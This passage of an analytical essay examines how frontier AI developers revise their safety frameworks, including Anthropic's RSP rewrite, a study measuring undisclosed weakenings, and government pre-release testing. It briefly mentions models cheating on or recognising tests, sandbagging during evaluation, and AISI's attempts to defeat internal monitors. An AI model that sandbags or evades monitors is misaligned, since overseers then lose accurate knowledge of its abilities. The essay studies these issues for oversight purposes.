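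That is probably the usual situation. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that leading American developers are often only a few months apart. Williams and Freund also point out that Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards, which it could lower if rivals did not match them, but now begins with weaker ones and strengthens them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

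### What Anthropic's reasons justify

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the rewrite: its thresholds had proved ambiguous, the political climate had turned against regulation, and it might be unable to meet the highest requirements alone.

Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But the tests could not show that the risk was high either, and a long laboratory trial had not settled the question. This failure of measurement is a good reason to change how Anthropic judges whether a model has reached a threshold, but not to drop the pause, because the danger could just as easily be greater than the tests suggest as smaller.

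Anthropic had hoped that governments would be helping to enforce strong safeguards by the time models needed them. The political climate changed, and that help did not come. This made the old plan less likely to work, but it did not make any model safer.

Anthropic's argument rests mainly on the difficulty of complying alone. It cites a RAND report for the claim that protection against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible". It also argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. This could be true, but it depends on how far behind the others are, whether they would respond to a pause, and how much good Anthropic does by staying at the frontier. Evaluations of Anthropic's models can't answer the last question, and the company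 has an obvious interest in the answer. Anthropic also acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

Some critics accept much of this but still object. Oliver Habryka, in the discussion under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He thought the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that the company should answer for breaking a promise. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, agreed that announcing the change early was better than quietly breaking the pledge later, but argued that people had relied on the pledge and that the reversal would make future cooperation harder.

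Karnofsky replied that he had always expected the first policy to change fundamentally, and that he had seen few specific examples of who promised what to whom. Anthropic had reserved the right to revise the policy, but people could reasonably have expected it to adjust the safeguards and thresholds while keeping the principle of pausing when it could not meet them. A company that wants credit for a commitment should say from the start which parts it might withdraw, and under what conditions.

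Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic did not wait until the pledge was about to restrict it because the old requirements were distorting daily work and a last-minute change would have sent other developers a worse signal. Williams and Freund similarly preferred an honest change to a pledge that Anthropic would not keep, or an exit clause that would tempt it to understate how much risk it was adding. These are good reasons for the timing of the change but weaker reasons for its size, since Anthropic could have made more unconditional promises that were easy to keep, such as requiring its board to approve the release of especially capable models.

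In November 2026, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), relaying the Financial Times, reported that Anthropic had activated part of its safety policy. On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so its safety and security work could keep up, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reported that the company had also postponed training its next model from November to January. Amodei said the company had raised its standards for training and that no incident had prompted the delay.

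Anthropic was willing to slow down without its old pledge, which is evidence against the harshest predictions. Thezvi had promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost, though it is debatable whether at least six weeks is long enough. But a company that pauses voluntarily can also decide when to resume. Amodei himself called for a law that would let regulators block the training or release of a model.

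### What happens when tests are inconclusive

Anthropic's biology tests could not establish whether its models were dangerous or safe. A decision rule has to cover inconclusive results like these, and OpenAI's cyber designations are one way to handle them.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels of dangerous ability, High and Critical. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cyber at launch, which it did as a precaution (*GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, February 2026). On 7 August, OpenAI said that it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. On 1 September it designated Astra Critical, and two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers, with its most powerful cyber abilities restricted.

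Under a precautionary rule like this, the developer applies the protections unless it can show that the model has not reached the threshold. The result can be very different from waiting for proof that the model has reached it, even if the threshold stays the same.

Suppose the invented developer's threshold is a true success rate of 50%, and its model succeeds in four of ten attempts. The 95% Wilson interval runs from 17% to 69%. A developer that waits for proof would say that the model has not reached the threshold, while one that must rule out that possibility would have to treat the model as if it had reached it. With ten attempts, the whole interval would fall below 50% only if the model succeeded at most once. With 100 attempts, 40 successes would be few enough. A developer that believes its model is safe therefore has a reason to test more under the precautionary rule, but a reason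 to test less under a rule that requires proof that the threshold has been reached.

A simple calculation shows when precaution is worth its cost. Let *p* be the chance that the model has reached the threshold, *H* the harm that the protections would prevent if it has, and *C* the cost of the protections. The developer should add them when

*p* > *C* / *H*

If the harm would be 20 times the burden of the precaution, a 5% chance of harm is enough to justify it. Nobody knows *p* or *H* precisely for a frontier model, but the formula explains why the same doubtful result can justify a filter but not a halt. It also suggests why precaution may have been easier for OpenAI than for Anthropic. OpenAI could designate Astra as Critical and still release a restricted version, while the higher levels of Anthropic's old policy could have forced the company to stop.

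Precaution has a drawback that the formula leaves out. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk was low. More than nine months later, according to Karnofsky, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic found that this uncertainty weakened its case when it asked other companies and governments to act. Developers that use a precautionary rule should say whether they have found a dangerous ability or only failed to rule it out, because the label "High" or "Critical" alone doesn't make this clear. OpenAI made this distinction for Astra in August.

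### Criteria that move by themselves

If a criterion compares a model with whatever else is available, its meaning can shift even when the developer leaves the wording unchanged.

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that allow cyber misuse. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes four scores, each from zero to three:

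| Score | Zero | Three |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Adds nothing to existing models and tools | Gives about the same ability as a model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one narrow purpose | Works across at least two unrelated kinds of cyber activity |
| Ease of deployment | Needs continual expert guidance | Lets a novice automate a task with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Takes great expense or special access to find | Anyone can look it up |

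The first two scores measure severity, and the others measure likelihood. Reviewers combine them into a rating from low to critical. The capability gain score limits how much the other scores can change that rating. The Forum is taking comments on its Jailbreak Rating Framework until 21 December and advises against relying on it before then. It also stresses that a jailbreak with a score of zero may still be harmful, and that developers should handle it under their ordinary policies.

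Capability gain is a sensible measure for a team deciding which weakness to repair first. If attackers can already do something with a free tool, fixing a model that also does it may prevent little harm. But as other tools improve, the same jailbreak could score two in 2026 and zero in 2028, even if the ability it gives attackers hasn't changed.

Over several releases, this can hide a large increase in danger. Suppose reviewers could put cyber ability on a single scale, and each year's new model, once jailbroken, added five points to what attackers could already get:

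| Year | Already available | New model when jailbroken | Gain over current tools | Gain over 2026 tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 20 | 25 | 5 | 5 |
| 2027 | 25 | 30 | 5 | 10 |
| 2028 | 30 | 35 | 5 | 15 |

A reviewer who considers a gain of five points tolerable would approve every release, even though attackers gain 15 points over three years. Each release raises the level of what is "already available", which makes the next one look harmless. Unrepaired jailbreaks have the same effect. If one company leaves a weakness open, a similar weakness in a rival's model gives attackers nothing new, so the rival has less reason to fix it.

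If the comparison group in an uplift study uses last year's models instead of internet search alone, the measured uplift will probably shrink, even if the new model helps people more than any before it. The Frontier Model Forum called the choice of baseline an open question in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025). In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined 12 companies' frameworks, found that several measured risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could let the whole industry weaken its standards over time.

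Reviewers can avoid most of this by reporting two comparisons, one with current tools and one with the tools that were available on a fixed date. The current comparison helps them decide what to repair, and the fixed one shows how far the total danger has risen. They also need to define "available" so that a restricted model that a few vetted companies can use does not count as something criminals already have.

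Anthropic accepted part of this in version 3.0. It promised to say when its models pose significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other developers. If a comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must approve the report. These commitments should make the industry's drift easier to notice, but they don't prevent it.

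### Crash-test stars

American crash-test ratings show how to change a scale openly when it stops being useful. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration began giving cars up to five stars in the 1990s. By the 2000s most new cars earned four or five, so the stars did little to help buyers choose. In 2008 the agency announced a stricter system, starting with the 2011 model year. The new system added a side-impact test against a pole and made more use of a crash dummy the size of a small woman. An unchanged car could lose stars, and the agency told buyers not to compare the new ratings with the old ones.

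Manufacturers knew about the stricter tests before they took effect, and buyers knew where the old scale ended. Developers and evaluators could copy both practices. But raising the standard has a different effect in a test of dangerous abilities. A high score meant a safer car, so raising the standard made the top rating harder to earn. In an AI model, a high score means more ability to cause harm, so if a developer raises the threshold because most models reach it, fewer models will need strong safeguards. Saturation is a reason to build a harder test, but it doesn't show that the old level of ability was harmless.

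The agency also kept the ratings separate from the legal safety standards that every new car must meet. It can make the ratings stricter to distinguish good cars from better ones without changing the legal minimum. AI reviewers could similarly rank jailbreaks against current tools while keeping a fixed level of harm that no developer may exceed without stronger protections.

### Rules for making a revision

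The criteria should be revisable, but only through a fixed process. This works better than either fixing the criteria or letting them be revised freely.

A framework can name the events that will trigger a revision. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report on preparing for advanced AI, recommends concrete, observable triggers for reassessing plans, such as an AI system completing weeks-long software projects without human help. For thresholds, suitable triggers would include a serious fault found in a test, a new study of how attacks happen, or models reaching the limit of what the test can measure. A scheduled review would catch gradual changes that no single event reveals. If a developer proposes a revision when none of these has happened, outsiders have good reason to ask what prompted it.

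The developer should also set the new criterion before seeing results from the models it will apply to. Anthropic's rewrite did not meet this standard. On 10 February 2026 it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its lower threshold for automated AI research, but that this was getting harder to rule out. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed that threshold and left only a higher one. Karnofsky had been pushing for the rewrite for about a year, so Opus 4.6 probably did not cause it. Anthropic had also published a report on the model's sabotage risk, although its policy did not require one. Still, when a change follows a model's results this closely, outsiders can't easily tell whether the developer had already planned it or made it because of those results.

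Developers almost always have some results from the next model, so they can't realistically revise a criterion before knowing anything about that model's performance. They can apply the old criterion to any model already in testing and the new criterion starting with the model after it. A stricter criterion can apply at once if the danger is urgent.

For a period after the change, the developer should judge each model by both sets of criteria and publish both results. The results will probably agree most of the time, and the informative cases are those where the old criteria would have stopped a release that the new ones allow. In those cases, a developer that believes the old criteria were mistaken should be able to explain why that particular model is safe to release. Using both sets also shows whether the revision loosened the criteria, meaning that it allows something the old version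 would have stopped, however the developer describes the change.

Loosening a criterion should require more evidence than tightening one. A criterion tightened by mistake may deprive customers of some useful features until the developer corrects it, but one loosened by mistake may let an attacker cause harm that nobody can undo. The extra evidence should depend on the reason for the change. If a test was faulty, repairing and rerunning it may be enough. If the reason is competition, the developer should show what its rivals are doing, explain why following them would reduce the total risk, and state plainly that it is accepting more risk than before.

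This asymmetry could make criteria steadily stricter, with each scare adding a rule that nobody can later remove. Karnofsky worries that if people treat every relaxation as dishonourable, companies will become afraid to admit mistakes. They may also avoid making strict promises. One remedy is to give precautionary rules a review date. If a developer tightens a threshold because it can't rule out a danger, it could commit to re-examining the evidence within six months and to publishing what evidence would justify relaxing the rule. The rule would stay in force until the review was finished, so the developer could not loosen it by failing to do the review.

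## How can outsiders tell a correction from a weakening?

Rules for revising criteria help outsiders only if outsiders can find the changes. To judge a revision, they need to know which commitments the developer changed, whether each became stronger or weaker, why, and whether the developer now does anything differently. A change can be both a correction and a weakening, as when a developer loosens a requirement because the test behind it was faulty.

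xAI's first framework shows how little an outsider may have to go on. The draft of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI's Grok 4, released that July, exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking, and the final framework in August no longer contained them. xAI may have decided that the thresholds were badly designed, but it published no account of the revision.

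Stelling and colleagues scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would have scored 54%. Two companies revised their frameworks during the assessment, and both lost marks on some criteria. xAI had committed to having outside experts test its safeguards, but later said only that it "may" show such experts unredacted versions of its publications. Google DeepMind's framework had named three internal councils with a role in its decisions, but the revised version referred instead to an "appropriate governance function". The team concluded that without a list of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has learned something or lowered its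 standards.

### Measuring what developers leave out

In *Silent Revision* (2026), Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute measured how much developers disclose when they revise a framework. Zhu collected the public versions of the same twelve developers' frameworks, along with whatever each developer had published about its revisions. Seven developers had published at least two versions. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions, tracing each commitment from the older text to the newer one and looking for new commitments. The comparison produced 710 entries.

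A commitment here is any statement by a developer that it will follow a practice, however weakly worded, from "must" down to "may". For each commitment, Zhu recorded whether the developer had kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or added it, or moved it to another document. A *material change* alters what a commitment requires, which for Zhu means its scope, its threshold or trigger, who has to act, how binding it is, what the developer discloses, or what follows from a result. Rewording a commitment without changing its force does not count.

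For each material change, Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the developer's own account of the revision would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction. There were three possible answers:

- **Announced.** Meta used to rule out releasing a high-risk model, but now allows release if it can reduce the risk enough. Its change log describes this as a move from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".
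- **Partially announced.** Microsoft used to discuss improvements to its framework every six months and now does so at least every twelve. Its change log mentions "adjusting the update cadence" without giving the direction.
- **Silent.** OpenAI had promised to keep giving outside researchers and governments access for testing. Only a discretionary clause about third-party evaluation remains, and none of the twelve items in OpenAI's change log mentions the difference.

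The *silent revision rate* is the share of material changes that the developer's account fails to identify. If *M* is the number of material changes, *S* the number that are silent and *P* the number that are partially announced, then

strict rate = (*S* + *P*) / *M*

lenient rate = *S* / *M*

The strict rate counts a partial announcement as a failure to disclose, and the lenient rate does not. The difference between the two rates is the share of changes that were partially announced, where a reader learns roughly where to look but not what happened.

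For example, Anthropic made a small revision to its Responsible Scaling Policy in April 2026, from version 3.0 to version 3.1. Zhu traced 61 commitments and found five material changes, of which four weakened a commitment and one added a new one. Anthropic had published a redline, a marked-up text that shows every insertion and deletion, so all five changes were visible and both rates were zero.

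Zhu then set the marked-up text aside and read only Anthropic's two written summaries. The summaries fully described three of the five changes. For a fourth, about how Anthropic uses internal feedback on its risk reports, they gave the subject but not the direction. They omitted the fifth, which concerned when an internal model needs a risk report. The strict rate, which counts the fourth change as missed, was 2/5 (40%), and the lenient rate was 1/5 (20%).

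### What the developers' accounts missed

For eight of the twelve revisions in the main study, the developer described the changes but provided no marked-up text. Some descriptions were itemised change logs, and others were narratives, such as a blog post announcing the new version.

| Revision | Form of account | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | Itemised | 79 | 56% | 15% |
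| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | Narrative | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, Beta to 2 | Itemised | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | Narrative | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | Itemised | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | Itemised | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, 2025 to 2026 | Itemised | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | Narrative | 24 | 71% | 25% |
| All eight | | 392 | 64% | 30% |

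These accounts fully described 140 of the 392 changes, partly described another 134, and did not mention the remaining 118.

xAI made the other four revisions. It published no account of any of them, so Zhu assigned them no rate, which leaves the company that disclosed the least out of the overall figures. Counting xAI's 88 material changes as silent would raise the overall strict rate to 71% and the lenient rate to 43%.

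A long explanation could still be incomplete. Anthropic's account of version 3.0, in which it dropped its general pledge to pause, was by far the longest in the sample at more than 14,000 words, but it left out 27 of the 86 changes. One of these was the removal of a promise to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards. Stelling and colleagues had cited the same revision as an example of more transparent change because Anthropic explained its reasoning at such length. That judgement is fair, since Anthropic explained its most important decision thoroughly, but a reader of the explanation would still have missed many of the other changes.

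Zhu also found that 230 of the 306 material changes to existing commitments (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it out of the framework. Including the 173 commitments that developers added lowers that share to 48%. So developers usually loosened an existing commitment when they changed it, but the frameworks didn't necessarily become weaker overall. These counts don't measure whether a new commitment is worth more or less than the one it replaces.

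On the strict measure, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient measure, the figures were 33% and 30%, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers were therefore about as likely to mention the subject of a commitment when they weakened it as when they strengthened it, but less likely to make clear which way the commitment had moved. For example, Google DeepMind's threshold for automated AI research had referred to progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". Version 3.0 refers only to "historical rates", while the company said in its announcement that it had sharpened its definitions.

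Zhu does not infer that anyone meant to hide anything. The people who write a change log may just be proud of what they added. They may also describe a revision by theme, as they thought of it while drafting, and overlook individual commitments.

### How far the figures can be trusted

Zhu designed the coding rules, expected a particular result and settled the disputed cases. No other person coded the commitments independently. A version of Anthropic's Claude helped with the first pass through all 710 entries, and Zhu individually reviewed 244 of them. To check the results, Zhu had Claude models repeat the work three times and re-examined the 249 entries on which any of these runs disagreed with the earlier coding. Zhu also had fresh copies of the model code those entries again without seeing the answers.

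The checks lowered the lenient rate from 53% to 30% and the strict rate from 67% to 64%. Most of the drop in the lenient rate came from entries that Zhu had first coded as silent and then moved to partially announced. The lenient rate is therefore very sensitive to how specific a developer's summary must be to count as mentioning a change.

Zhu also had two other Claude models code a sample of 50 entries. Krippendorff's alpha, a common measure of agreement between coders, is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. The models agreed closely with Zhu on whether a change was material (0.94 and 1.00) but much less on how well the developer had announced it (0.59 and 0.60, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions). On this sample, their strict rates were 52% and 55%, compared with Zhu's 58%, so the overall finding doesn't depend on a single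 coder. But all the coders except Zhu were models from one company, which may share blind spots, and they all followed Zhu's rules.

The sample is also small, with only eight revisions, and Anthropic's two account for 42% of the changes in the table. The 70% and 52% come from 187 weakenings and 54 strengthenings, but changes within one revision are not independent, because the same people described them in the same document. Weakenings were silent more often than strengthenings in seven of the eight revisions. If direction made no difference, a split at least that uneven, either way, would occur about 7% of the time. Some of those seven comparisons rest on very few cases. OpenAI's revision, for example, contained only two strengthenings.

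Some of the coding rules raise the figures. Zhu counted a commitment as weakened if a change strengthened it in one way and weakened it in another. Leaving out these mixed changes lowers the share of weakenings from 75% to 70%. If a developer mentioned one change in a section of its framework, a reader might check the rest of that section and find the others. Counting sections instead of commitments, and treating a section as announced if the developer announced any change in it, also lowers the strict rate to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

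None of this changes the broad finding that a reader who relied on the developers' accounts would have missed a large part of what changed. The exact rates, and the difference between weakenings and strengthenings, are much less certain.

### Weaker promises and weaker practice

Even a perfect list of weakened commitments would not show that developers had become less careful. Stelling and colleagues point out that a developer might strengthen its internal work while simplifying the document it publishes. For example, a developer might promise monthly tests, find that daily automated checks catch more problems, and replace the promise with a vaguer one about "regular testing". Zhu's method would count this as a weakening, even though the developer now tests more often.

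A developer's practice can also change while the text of its framework stays the same, and outsiders who track only the text would miss the change. xAI committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually publish them.

A weaker promise matters even when practice stays the same, because outsiders can't rely on the practice continuing. The developer that tests daily could stop next month without breaking its commitment. California requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks, and Stelling and colleagues note that each violation can cost up to a million dollars. When such a developer weakens a commitment, it also reduces what the state can enforce.

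Outsiders need other evidence to find out what a developer does in practice, which can come from reports on individual models, audits, or employees. California's law prohibits a developer from punishing employees who tell the attorney general that they have reasonable cause to believe it has broken the law. But outsiders can use these sources to judge a revision only if they know what the developer had promised before. Zhu points out that auditors who read only the latest version will measure the developer against its weakened promises without knowing that it once made stronger ones.

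### What the law requires

In Europe, developers of the most capable models can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing its Code of Practice. According to Zhu, the Code requires signatories to assess their frameworks at least every twelve months, attach a changelog to each update explaining how and why the framework changed, and give the update to the AI Office within five business days. The Office can therefore compare each version with the last and ask about anything the changelog omits.

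The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies its strictest duties to developers with annual revenue above 500 million dollars that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 calculations. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, which the bill created, requires these developers to review their frameworks at least once a year and update them "as appropriate". If a developer makes a material modification, it must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. It may black out trade secrets and security-sensitive passages if it describes what kind of information it removed and why, and keeps the full version for five years.

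The law does not define "material modification", so developers are the first to judge which changes need a justification. It also doesn't require them to mark the changes or keep the old version online. A developer could comply by publishing a new document with a few paragraphs about its main purpose.

The California law requires much more of developers in reporting changes than in keeping tests up to date. A framework must describe how the developer takes account of standards and best practices, and what would trigger an update. But a developer that reviews a saturated test and keeps it has still carried out its annual review. The law would require a better test only if the developer's own framework did. The European Code goes further by calling for elicitation methods that minimise sandbagging, as Apollo Research has pointed out. A developer using an outdated method could fall short of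 that requirement even if it had reported every change to its framework.

Minimum requirements can also become the norm. Microsoft said it moved from six-monthly to yearly discussions to align the schedule "with regulatory obligations". California and the European Code both require at least one review a year, so Microsoft could halve the frequency it had promised and still comply with both.

An earlier version of California's bill would also have required developers to undergo a yearly third-party audit of whether they followed their own safety protocols. The requirement would have started only in 2030, to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow, according to a committee analysis for the California Assembly. Legislators later dropped the audits and other provisions to address opponents' concerns, according to a further analysis for the California Assembly (2025).

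New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. An audit can reveal whether a developer did what it promised, which comparing texts cannot, but how much it reveals depends on what the auditor examines. Stelling and colleagues found that Anthropic's 2025 framework limited its outside reviews to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Under that limit, a reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had run a test on time, but not judge whether the test was any good. Such audits also don't keep evaluation methods current, because a developer can comply by running an obsolete test if its procedure calls for it.

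### Justifications, marked-up texts and lists

A developer can make a revision easier to check by explaining it, publishing a marked-up text, or listing each material change and its direction.

| | What a reader learns | What may stay hidden | Cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justification | Why the developer made the changes it discusses | Any change it doesn't discuss | Writing and legal review |
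| Marked-up text | Every change in wording | Which edits matter, and why the developer made them | Very little, since software can produce it |
| Itemised list | Each material change and its direction | Anything the developer omits or considers immaterial | Someone has to check every commitment |

A marked-up text takes the least effort of these and is the hardest to manipulate, but it works best for small revisions. The marked-up text for version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy contained 15 edits, few enough for a patient reader to check. Nine produced the five material changes, and six were editorial, such as a new date. After a complete rewrite, almost every line would be marked, and the reader would have to do most of Zhu's work to find out what had changed. Anthropic did not publish a marked-up text for version 3.0, the policy's largest revision.

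Zhu proposes that the law require developers to list each material change and its direction, in a form readers can check against the text. Zhu adds that a marked-up text would satisfy this duty, but the version 3.1 example suggests it would not. Anthropic's publications did not state the direction of two of the five changes, so readers of the marked-up text had to work it out.

The evidence that lists work is weaker than Zhu's proposal might suggest. Itemised accounts had a strict rate of 61%, compared with 70% for narratives, but the difference could be due to chance. Developers that published more items tended to have lower rates, with a rank correlation of −0.58, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. But the correlation shrinks to −0.13 when the number of items is taken relative to the number of changes, and there were only eight revisions.

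However, Zhu is proposing a list of every material change, which the lists developers have published so far are not. Microsoft's had six items for 21 material changes, and OpenAI's had twelve for 42. A complete list would have a silent revision rate of zero by definition. Developers might not write complete lists, but outsiders could check them if a marked-up text were published alongside.

The three methods therefore work best together. Readers can use the marked-up text to check that the list is complete, and the list to see which edits matter. The justification can then focus on the commitments that became weaker. For version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic would have had to list 86 changes. At half an hour each, that is 43 hours, or about a week for one person, which is small compared with the work of writing a 14,000-word explanation.

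Developers also need to keep old versions available and give every new text its own version number. Anthropic's separate Frontier Compliance Framework has a change log covering four versions, but Anthropic has withdrawn the first three from the site that hosted them, so readers can't check the changes it lists. Meta replaced version 1.1 of its framework with a different text under the same version number within two months of publishing it. The new text dropped "match or" from a passage about models that match or exceed the most capable ones, which narrowed the scope of the whole framework.

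Until developers do this, outsiders can keep their own copies. Zhu has published the collected frameworks with a digital fingerprint for each file, so readers can detect any later alteration. The Midas Project, a non-profit group, logs changes to AI companies' policies, including changes the companies did not announce.

### Would a duty to list changes backfire?

The main objection to such a duty is that it could make frameworks worse. A developer that had to publish a list of 60 weakened commitments would expect critics to quote the number without asking whether the changes were sensible, so it might leave a bad requirement in place to avoid embarrassment. It could also write vaguer frameworks, because these would contain fewer commitments that it might later weaken, and because detailed commitments can create legal liability. A developer not legally required to publish a framework might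 decide not to have one. Stelling and colleagues recognise part of this problem, noting that frameworks also help companies learn how to manage new risks and that flexibility may be appropriate for that purpose.

They reply that liability reflects the accountability that frameworks are supposed to provide. This is a good answer for documents that legislators and customers rely on. A company can experiment in its internal procedures, where it doesn't have to list anything, and publish only the commitments it is prepared to defend.

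Some evidence counts against the fear that developers would stop revising their frameworks. Anthropic published four revisions of its policy between April and July 2026, each with a marked-up text. But these revisions were probably easier to expose to scrutiny than the February rewrite, for which it published no marked-up text. A full list of changes may deter developers more than a marked-up text does, because they have to state in their own words that they have weakened something.

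Vagueness is the more serious danger. A duty to list changes would discourage a developer from replacing a precise commitment with a vague one, because the replacement would appear on the list as a weakening. But it would not fix a framework that was vague from the start, and it would give new developers a reason to write one. To prevent that, the law would also have to set a minimum for what frameworks contain. California's law does this only partly, since it lists ten subjects that a framework must address but lets developers decide how precise to be.

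Legislators could reduce the legal risk of honest mistakes while keeping the list. California's ban on misleading statements already exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. The same protection could cover a developer that misjudged whether a change was material, if it had also published the marked-up text.

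## What do companies and governments need to tell each other?

A list of changes shows outsiders what a developer has promised, but not whether it has judged a particular model correctly. To check that judgement, reviewers need facts that no single organisation has. The developer knows how it trained the model, which harness gets the most out of it, how the safeguards work and what has gone wrong inside the company. Governments know more about the criminals and hostile states that might misuse the model, and AISI noted in 2024 that state evaluators can build that knowledge into their tests. State evaluators may also have tested several companies' unreleased models, which a developer normally can't do.

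Suppose a developer tests whether its model can break into a network and finds that it usually can't. Government analysts know from investigating real attacks that criminals seldom have trouble breaking in, but get stuck later, when they try to stay unnoticed. The analysts test the model on that later step, but with a basic harness, and it fails again. Both conclude that the model adds little danger. If the analysts had told the developer which step to test, and the developer had explained how to build a better harness, they might have found that the model can help criminals stay unnoticed.

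| What they share | Who provides it | Error it helps prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Access before release | Developer | Discovering a danger when customers already have the model |
| A version with reduced safeguards | Developer | Mistaking a refusal for inability |
| Records of the model's reasoning | Developer | Missing signs that the model cheated or recognised the test |
| Advice on elicitation | Developer | Mistaking a weak harness for a weak model |
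| Reports of internal incidents | Developer | Testing only for behaviour that outsiders have thought of |
| Detailed test results | Government | Leaving a weakness in place, or trusting a faulty internal test |
| Threat information | Government | Protecting against the wrong attack |

Some of these are of little use without the others. Testers who receive a version with reduced safeguards the day before release may find a weakness, but the developer will have no time to fix it. The developer also advises testers on how to elicit the model's abilities, and it usually benefits from a low score on dangerous ones. Testers should therefore also try their own set-up and report the higher score.

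When a government tests a model, it has to give the developer enough detail to act on. Suppose the government's test finds that a model has reached a threshold and the developer's own test finds that it hasn't. If the government reports only its verdict, the developer can't tell which test is at fault. With the transcripts from the government's test, the developer could see whether the model cheated or had a better harness. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release. A developer can fix a vulnerability like these only if AISI describes it well enough for engineers to reproduce it.

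### The American agreements

On 5 May 2026 the American testing centre, then still called CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit the commerce secretary's directives and the White House's AI Action Plan. The agreements let CAISI test models before and after release and do research with the companies. By the time of the announcement, it had evaluated some advanced models that were still unreleased.

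The agreements also support testing in classified settings, where testers can compare a model's answers with secret information, such as how a weapon works, without giving that information to the developer. Experts from other parts of government can take part, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group on AI and national security.

In March, CAISI began working with the non-profit OpenMined on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026). If such methods work, a government might be able to test a model without seeing the company's secrets, or have the company run the test without showing it the questions.

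CAISI described the improvements that companies make after its tests as voluntary. In June the government began to ask for more. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that President Trump had signed an executive order on examining the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, though participation was voluntary. Later that month, at the administration's request, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration had approved, but said it did not think such a process should become "the long-term default".

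A developer that expects its disclosures to lead to restrictions has a reason to disclose less. The government could weaken that incentive by announcing in advance which findings would lead it to ask for a limited release. It could also be harsher on a company that hides a danger than on one that reports it.

### The British arrangements

AISI also relies on voluntary agreements. It signed a new research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025, and in May 2026 it began a collaboration with Microsoft that includes testing high-risk capabilities and safeguards. Besides testing models, AISI has tried to defeat the monitors that frontier companies use internally, and it published early lessons from that work in July 2026. AISI shares its findings with the developers, national security partners and foreign counterparts, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier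 AI Trends Report factsheet*.

AISI's annual budget is about eight times that of its American counterpart, according to the Associated Press report *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (WSOC-TV, 2026). But most of the leading developers are American, and AISI has no legal power to make any company hand over a model. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of this power among ten gaps Britain needs to close, along with the lack of independent verification of safety claims and of mandatory incident reporting.

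A legal power to require access would help only up to a point. Parliament could make access a condition of selling a model in Britain, as the EU in effect does by letting its AI Office evaluate models on the European market. But a company could respond by releasing its models later in Britain than elsewhere. An evaluator who obtains a model by legal order may also have to work without the developer's willing advice on how to get the best performance from it.

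### How much access is enough?

Evaluators who have access to a model may still see very little of it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish between access to the model, information about it and time to test it. They propose three levels of access:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | What it helps evaluators establish |
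|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 ("black-box") | Prompts and answers, sometimes with the model's reasoning | Minimal | That the model has an ability or weakness, if testing reveals one |
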